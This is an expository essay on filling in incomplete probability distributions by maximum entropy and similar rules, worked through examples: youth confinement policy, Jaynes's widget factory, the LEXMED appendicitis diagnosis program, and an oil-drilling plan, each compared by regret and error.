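A rule wins this contest by giving a solution in the middle of the group. Empirical likelihood and the Rényi entropy give the most extreme solutions, in opposite directions, and Shannon's is between them. If we leave out empirical likelihood, logical entropy wins with a largest score of 0.16, and it also wins all six simulations that Shannon's entropy won. The winner depends on which rules Golan and Perloff chose to include, so the result gives a decision maker little reason to trust any of the rules about a real die.

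### Confinement or release?

The comparison closest to a real decision uses data on young offenders in Utah, which Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin analysed in 1998. Judges sent 11 percent of them to residential confinement, and 23 percent of that group committed no new offence within two years. They released the other 89 percent without confinement, and 41 percent of those committed no new offence. Suppose the state must now confine everyone or release everyone, and it wants as few as possible to reoffend. (This leaves out the cost of confinement and the harm it does.)

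Nobody observed how the released offenders would have done in confinement, or how the confined offenders would have done if released. If we assume nothing about those outcomes, the success rates can be anywhere in these ranges.

| Policy | Observed success rate | Possible success rate for everyone | Midpoint | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confine everyone | 0.23 | 0.025 to 0.915 | 0.470 | 0.45 |
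| Release everyone | 0.41 | 0.365 to 0.475 | 0.420 | 0.55 |

Minimax regret picks confinement because its largest regret is smaller. Maximum entropy also picks confinement. Golan and Perloff complete each policy separately by splitting the unseen outcomes evenly between success and failure, which gives the two midpoints. Maximin picks release, which guarantees at least 0.365.

The decision to confine comes almost entirely from the even split. The success rate for confinement rises from an observed 0.23 to 0.47 because the completion assumes that half of the unseen 89 percent would have succeeded in confinement. The rate for release hardly changes, from 0.41 to 0.42, because only 11 percent of its outcomes are missing. Even if every confined offender had reoffended, the midpoint for confinement would be 0.445, and both rules would still confine everyone. A policy that judges rarely use gets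 a score near one half almost regardless of how it performs, and here one half is higher than the observed success rate for release.

Assuming that judges sentenced at random would give the opposite answer, since 0.41 is higher than 0.23. That assumption is also doubtful, because judges may have confined the offenders most likely to reoffend. If so, 0.23 understates how well confinement would work for offenders as a whole, but that doesn't justify expecting one half.

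If the state could treat offenders differently, minimax regret would confine 55 percent and release 45 percent, which lowers the largest regret from 0.45 to 0.25. Manski defends such splits as a way to diversify, but acknowledges that laws or norms requiring equal treatment may forbid them.

Golan and Perloff then simulate choices between two treatments and report that maximum entropy has a lower largest regret than Manski's rule for samples in 38 of 40 cases. With no restriction on the unseen outcomes, the largest regret is about 0.27 to 0.30 for maximum entropy and 0.34 to 0.40 for Manski's rule. This is puzzling because the two rules should make the same choices. In the Utah problem, Manski's rule is to compute a number z and release everyone if z is above one half. But z minus one half equals the midpoint for release minus the midpoint for confinement. Completing each policy separately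 and picking the one with the higher success rate therefore leads to the same choice as Manski's rule in every sample, and so to the same regret.

The lower figures must come from using the completion differently or scoring it differently. Golan and Perloff treat regret and mean squared error as the same thing in their table. But the regret of a treatment choice is the probability of choosing the worse treatment times the loss from choosing it, which isn't a squared error. The reported advantage is therefore weak evidence that maximum entropy leads to better treatment choices.

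The two rules lead to different choices if we add an assumption that Manski uses in other simulations, that the success rates of seen and unseen cases differ by at most one half. The success rate of unseen offenders in confinement could then be at most 0.73, and the success rate for confining everyone at most about 0.68. The largest regret from releasing everyone falls to 0.31, while the largest regret from confining everyone is still 0.44. The minimax-regret choice is now to release everyone, but the maximum-entropy choice is still to confine them, because an even split of the unseen outcomes already satisfies the new limit.

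## How well have such decisions turned out in practice?

In 1963 Jaynes applied maximum entropy to a decision in a factory that makes widgets in three colours. The factory can make 200 widgets a day, all of one colour, and the manager picks the colour each morning before the day's orders arrive. She wants to leave as few widgets undelivered as possible. *The Widget Problem*, lecture notes that label the colours red, green and blue, gives the information she receives at each stage.

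| Stage | New information | Red | Green | Blue | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Widgets in stock | 100 | 150 | 50 | Blue |
| 2 | Average number of widgets ordered per day | 50 | 100 | 10 | Green |
| 3 | Average number of separate orders per day | 2/3 | 10 | 1/2 | Red |

At the first stage she knows nothing about orders, so she treats the colours alike and makes blue, which would run out first.

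At the second stage, a state is the number of widgets of each colour that customers order that day. The averages are constraints on means, so the completion has the same form as Jaynes's die. Each additional red widget multiplies the probability by 50/51, each green one by 100/101 and each blue one by 10/11. Orders then exceed the stock with probability 0.14 for red, 0.22 for green and less than 0.01 for blue. If a colour has average orders A and the factory has S widgets of it, the expected number undelivered is

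A × (A/(A + 1))^S.

Making a colour raises its S by 200. Green benefits most.

The third stage adds the average order size, which is 75 widgets for red, 20 for blue and 10 for green. A state now lists how many orders of each size arrive. Tribus and Fitts (1968), in *The Widget Problem Revisited*, point out that the exact solution is an unusual distribution. The choice changes because two large red orders on one day can empty the shelf, while ten small green orders tend to average out.

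| Colour made | Expected undelivered, stage 2 | Expected undelivered, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 22.7 | 9 |
| Green | 10.1 | 20 |
| Blue | 29.4 | 24 |

(The notes print 10.6 for green at stage 2, but the terms they add come to 10.06.)

At a fourth stage the manager learns that the day's first order is for 40 widgets. The notes again give red as the choice, with a question mark. Making red would leave about 14 widgets undelivered on average, compared with about 24 for blue. But a manager who looked at the shelves would probably switch to blue, because only 10 blue widgets remain in stock if the order is for blue.

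Tribus and Fitts see the problem as an example of a decision that people can make accurately by intuition but would struggle to justify without maximum entropy. That seems fair for the third stage, but the second is less encouraging. If customers ordered exactly the average amounts every day, the stock would cover all the orders whatever the factory made. All the expected losses therefore come from daily variation, which the completion had to supply because the averages don't specify it. The completion overstated the variation in green orders and understated it in red ones, so the manager chose a colour that leaves twice as many widgets undelivered as red does when order sizes are taken into account. A real manager could have checked the variation in her order book.

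### A program for diagnosing appendicitis

LEXMED is a medical program from the late 1990s that used a maximum-entropy completion to propose treatments for real patients with suspected appendicitis. Manfred Schramm, Walter Rampf and their colleague Ertel developed it at Ravensburg-Weingarten University in Germany, with a hospital in Weingarten. Appendicitis is hard to diagnose. Up to a fifth of the appendixes that surgeons remove turn out to be healthy, and doctors also miss inflamed ones.

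Ertel and Schramm (1999), in *Combining Data and Knowledge by MaxEnt-Optimization of Probability Distributions*, started from about 15,000 records of patients who had had their appendix removed. A program that learned only from these records would have no information about people who arrived with stomach pain and went home without treatment. The developers took about 400 rules from the records and added about 100 from doctors and the medical literature to cover this group.

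Most of the rules give the probability of a symptom for patients with a particular diagnosis. For example, 9 percent of patients with an inflamed appendix have a white blood cell count above 20,000. Others give the probability of a symptom for patients with both a particular diagnosis and another symptom. The developers added these where the records showed the strongest connections.

The model has 14 symptoms and four diagnoses: inflamed appendix, perforated appendix, no illness that needs treatment, and something else. Together they have 20,643,840 possible combinations. Five hundred rules determine only a small part of the probability distribution over these combinations, and the program PIT filled in the rest. A doctor could then enter whatever examination results she had and get the probabilities of the four diagnoses within a second or two.

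LEXMED avoids one of the problems with completed models because some of its rules specify how common the diagnoses are. One sets the probability of an inflamed appendix at 0.40. Without such rules, appendicitis would have become less probable with each symptom that somebody described, as the disease did in the coughing example.

Doctors often gave a range instead of a single number, and the completion matters more in those cases. Suppose they said that between 1 and 5 percent of patients without appendicitis have a white cell count above 20,000. If no other rule constrains that figure, maximum entropy picks 5 percent, because that spreads the probability more evenly across the possible counts. For a patient whose probability of appendicitis was 0.40 beforehand, a count above 20,000 then raises it to 0.55. At 1 percent, it would rise to 0.86. When a symptom is rare, this default always treats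 it as weaker evidence than most of the range would imply.

*Learning from both experts and data* (2019) finds that the probabilistic expert systems of the 1980s did not address how to weigh experts' opinions against patient data. The maximum-entropy versions treated the experts' figures as constraints. LEXMED mostly avoids this problem by using records for one group of patients and experts' estimates for another. If a record and an expert disagreed about the same number, maximum entropy would not help to decide between them.

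### Working out one patient's treatment

LEXMED gives one patient a 25 percent chance of an inflamed appendix, 15 percent of a perforated one, 55 percent of no illness that needs treatment and 5 percent of something else. A doctor who went by the most probable diagnosis would send this patient home, despite a 40 percent chance of appendicitis.

The program instead uses a table of costs. Each entry estimates how much more a treatment costs than the best treatment for that diagnosis, including complications, time off work and long-term effects. A normal operation has an extra cost of 0 if the appendix is inflamed, 500 if it is perforated (an emergency operation would have been better), 5,800 if the patient needed no treatment and 6,000 if the problem is something else. Its expected extra cost is

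0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 500 + 0.55 × 5,800 + 0.05 × 6,000 = 3,565.

Nearly nine tenths of this comes from the chance that the patient needs no treatment. LEXMED repeats the calculation for the alternatives, such as an emergency operation, observation in hospital and observation at home, and proposes the treatment with the lowest result.

The developers also describe a version with only two treatments, operating and observing the patient at home. Suppose a missed appendicitis has a loss of 1 and an unnecessary operation has a loss of 0.6. This patient's probability of appendicitis is 0.40, so operating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and observing has an expected loss of 0.40. The program therefore proposes an operation, as it does whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 0.375. Because this patient is just above that threshold, a small error in the completed probability could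 change the treatment.

### What happened in the hospital

The developers tested the two-treatment version on 185 patients with suspected appendicitis at the Weingarten hospital. A tissue sample settled the diagnosis for those who had an operation, and researchers telephoned the patients who had gone home to ask whether they had stayed well.

With k at 0.6, LEXMED correctly identified 88 percent of the patients with appendicitis and 87 percent of those without it. The developers varied k to plot a curve of such pairs, which they compared with the results of three other methods. One was the established Ohmann score, in which a doctor adds up points for symptoms and operates if the total is high enough. The others were a points system and a neural network that the developers fitted to LEXMED's data. LEXMED did better than the Ohmann score at almost every setting, and its curve was also better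 than those of the other two methods.

These are good results for a small study, but 185 patients leave a wide margin of error. If 40 percent of them, or 74, had appendicitis, the 88 percent figure would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. LEXMED would have missed about 9 cases and proposed about 65 necessary operations and 14 unnecessary ones. About 18 percent of the operations it proposed would therefore have been unnecessary, which is close to surgeons' existing rate.

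The comparison also can't show how much maximum entropy contributed. LEXMED had rules from doctors about patients who were missing from the records, and its developers credit the combination of data and expert knowledge for its lead over the other methods. It also had rules about pairs of symptoms, whereas a points system implicitly treats symptoms as independent for patients with the same diagnosis. Testing the completion itself would require giving the same 500 rules to another method of filling in the missing probabilities.

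Another limitation is that the comparison measured only how well LEXMED ranked patients by their likelihood of appendicitis, whereas the cost table needs accurate probabilities. If the program doubled every patient's true odds, the ranking and the whole curve would stay the same, but the patient with a stated probability of 0.40 would really have one of 0.25. Operating would then have an expected cost of 0.45 and observing 0.25, so the proposed operation would be a mistake.

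Harland (2006), in *Computergestützte Entscheidungsfindung bei Akuter Appendizitis*, wrote a separate program that applied Bayes's theorem to a database of more than 2,000 patients and compared its diagnostic accuracy with LEXMED's. Harland still described appendicitis as difficult to diagnose. Because such comparisons only cover diagnosis, finding out whether patients are better off would require comparing the treatment they receive from doctors who do and do not use such a program.

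The hospital began testing a prototype in 1999, according to Ravensburg-Weingarten University's *LEXMED* page. The developers later wrote that the hospital used the program in practice and that it diagnosed about as well as an experienced surgeon, and therefore better than an average general practitioner. They saw it as a second opinion for doctors without a specialist nearby. They had little success selling it, which they blamed on conservative medical schools, patients' fear of dealing with a machine, and a German health system that did not reward better diagnoses. Hospitals might also have wanted evidence from more than 185 patients.

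### Tests on invented distributions

Researchers in decision analysis, a field that helps organisations make complicated choices, have tested completion on a larger scale using simulations. A computer generates a distribution, uses only part of it to fill in the rest, and measures how far the result is from the original.

Abbas (2006), in *Entropy methods for joint distributions in decision analysis*, uses maximum entropy to reduce the number of questions an expert has to answer. Four quantities with three possible values each have 81 combinations, so a full distribution requires 80 numbers. Many of these are awkward to estimate, such as the probability of a high price if demand is low, costs are average and a competitor has left the market. If the expert considers the quantities only two at a time, 32 numbers are enough to set the constraints. In the maximum-entropy distribution that satisfies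 them, the probability of each combination is a product of six factors, one for each pair.

In tests by Abbas and by Bickel and Smith (also 2006), maximum entropy was more accurate than assuming that all the quantities were independent. That assumption is easy to improve on when the expert has said how the quantities are related, because it ignores that information.

*Approximating Multivariate Distributions with Cumulative Residual Entropy* (Sutcu, 2015) compares maximum entropy with a closer alternative, which applies the entropy formula to the probabilities that a quantity exceeds each of its values. Sutcu generated random distributions, gave both methods the same partial information about them, and measured the error in three ways: the total of the differences between the true and completed probabilities, the total of the squared differences, and the largest single difference. With three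 variables, the alternative was closer to the truth in most cases by all three measures. With four variables, the two methods had very similar average errors.

The results depend on which distributions the computer generates. Abbas sampled uniformly from all possible distributions. With six yes-or-no variables, this puts each variable's probability between 0.38 and 0.62 about 95 percent of the time, so the test would almost never include a pair of safeguards that each fail once in a hundred demands. Good average accuracy in such a test is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in the cases where assuming independence is most dangerous.

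Measures of error also don't show which errors lead to wrong decisions. If the true probability of a white sphere in the container is 0.10, the completion is wrong by 0.08 for every combination of colour and shape, but the guesser still makes the best guess. If the plant's two safeguards fail together with probability 0.002, the completion is wrong by only 0.0019 for each combination, but the manager makes the wrong choice, accepting an expected loss of 2 to save a payment of 1. The average difference is about 40 times larger for the container.

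### Where to drill for oil

In *Approximating Joint Probability Distributions Given Partial Information*, Montiel and Bickel (2013) measured both kinds of error in one problem, taken from Bickel and Smith. An oil company can drill at six sites, one well at a time, and use each result to decide whether and where to drill next. Values are in millions of dollars.

| Well | Probability of oil | Value if there is oil | Value if not | Expected value alone |
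|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 60 | −35 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 15 | −20 | −2.85 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 30 | −35 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 5 | −40 | −2.65 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 40 | −20 | −0.20 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 80 | −20 | −2.00 |

No well is worth drilling by itself. But the company's experts also estimated how likely each well is to have oil if another does. If well 3 has oil, the probability for well 6 rises from 0.18 to 0.31, and drilling well 6 is worth 0.31 × 80 − 0.69 × 20 = 11. Drilling well 3, and then well 6 only if well 3 has oil, is worth −0.55 + 0.53 × 11, or about 5.3.

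That much follows from the experts' answers without any completion, but whether to drill well 1 after finding oil at both 3 and 6 does not. That decision depends on all three wells together, and the experts considered only pairs. A full distribution over the 64 possible results needs 63 numbers, and the experts supplied 21.

Montiel and Bickel compared four ways to fill in the rest.

- *Independence* ignores the information about pairs.
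- *Maximum entropy* uses it and makes the remaining relationships as close to independence as possible.
- The *analytic centre* is the consistent distribution with the largest sum of log p, which keeps it away from the edges of the consistent set. Golan and Perloff call the same rule empirical likelihood.
- The *sample average* is the average of four million distributions that a computer picked at random from the consistent set.

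To pick these distributions, the computer started from one member of the set, drew a line through it in a random direction, and moved to a random point on the part of the line inside the set. It then repeated this from the new point. With enough steps, the points cover the set evenly.

With the independence completion, the company doesn't drill at all. With maximum entropy, it starts at well 3 and goes on to well 6 if it finds oil. With either of the other two completions, it starts at well 2 and goes on to well 5, and sometimes also drills well 4 if most of the other wells have produced oil. Maximum entropy never gives a reason to drill well 4, because that well is independent of each other well individually, and maximum entropy makes it independent of all of them together.

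Montiel and Bickel then scored each completion, and the plan based on it, against the sampled distributions.

| Average over the sampled distributions | Independence | Maximum entropy | Analytic centre | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in probability | 0.0113 | 0.0063 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest difference in probability | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.173 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
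| Relative entropy (bits) | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Value of the plan ($ million) | 0 | 13.34 | 14.68 | 14.71 |
| Value lost by not knowing the true distribution ($ million) | 17.62 | 4.29 | 2.95 | 2.91 |

(The last row comes from a smaller sample of 160,000, because finding the best plan for one distribution took about 20 seconds.)

Maximum entropy is clearly better than independence and somewhat worse than the other two. Its plan was worth less than the analytic centre's under about 70 percent of the distributions. The completed model also overestimated the plan's value, at $14.4 million compared with an average of $13.34 million.

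### Does a different plan mean a worse decision?

The best plan was so sensitive to the missing probabilities that the 160,000 distributions produced 82,205 different best plans, only nine of which came up more than 50 times. Almost any completion would therefore give a plan that differs somewhere from the true best one.

It is fairer to compare only the first well in each plan. The best first well was well 2 for 66 percent of the distributions and well 3, the maximum-entropy choice, for 33 percent, so the recommended first action was wrong about two times out of three. Counting changed decisions makes maximum entropy look much worse here than measuring the money lost, because the mistake may cost little. Under the maximum-entropy distribution, the best plan that starts at well 2 is worth 14.3 million dollars, and the best that starts at well 3 is worth 14.4 million.

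The ranking of plans also depends on how they are scored. The plan based on the sample average had the highest average value, while the plan based on the analytic centre had the highest minimum, at 10.33 million. Montiel and Bickel also tried nine plans that were best unusually often. One of these was the best of all twelve plans under 26 percent of the distributions, a larger share than any other plan, although its average was only 14.42 million.

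The test was bound to favor the sample average. A plan's expected value is a weighted sum of its payoffs, so its average over the four million distributions equals its value under their average. The plan that is best for the sample average must therefore have the highest average value in any oil field. The sample average must also have the lowest average relative entropy. Weighting the distributions by Jaynes's counts of sequences would favor maximum entropy instead.

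Montiel and Bickel accept that their finding depends on treating the distributions as equally likely. Their better argument is that answers were missing because more questions would have been too difficult or taken too long to answer. The experts had not said that they had no idea how three wells were related. Maximum entropy does not distinguish between these two reasons for a missing answer.

The analytic centre does not have the same built-in advantage, and it is much easier to compute than an average of millions of distributions. It is also closely related to maximum entropy. *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods* (Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues) treats both as special cases of minimising relative entropy. With equal starting probabilities, maximum entropy minimises it in the usual direction, while the analytic centre minimises it in the opposite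 direction, as the inverse rule does for Judy Benjamin.

For the container, the analytic centre gives "white sphere" a probability of 0.166 instead of 0.18, and the guess is the same. For the two safeguards, it gives joint failure a probability of about 0.0033 instead of 0.0001, so the manager buys the third safeguard. That is the more sensible decision given what she knows, but there is no more evidence for 0.0033 than for 0.0001.

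One oil field can't show which completion is better in general. The thesis *Approximations, simulation, and accuracy of multivariate discrete probability distributions in decision analysis* uses the same sampling method and tests seven approximations with different numbers of variables and kinds of dependence. It reports that several new approximations outperform earlier methods. These tests still score methods against computer-generated distributions, and nobody drilled the six wells to see which plan made money.

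The oil example gives a company a reason to focus less on which completion to use and more on gathering information. Replacing maximum entropy with the sample average improves the plan by 1.37 million dollars on average, and learning the true distribution would improve it by a further 2.91 million. The experts could not supply all of that information, but even a few answers about three wells at a time might be worth more than a better completion.
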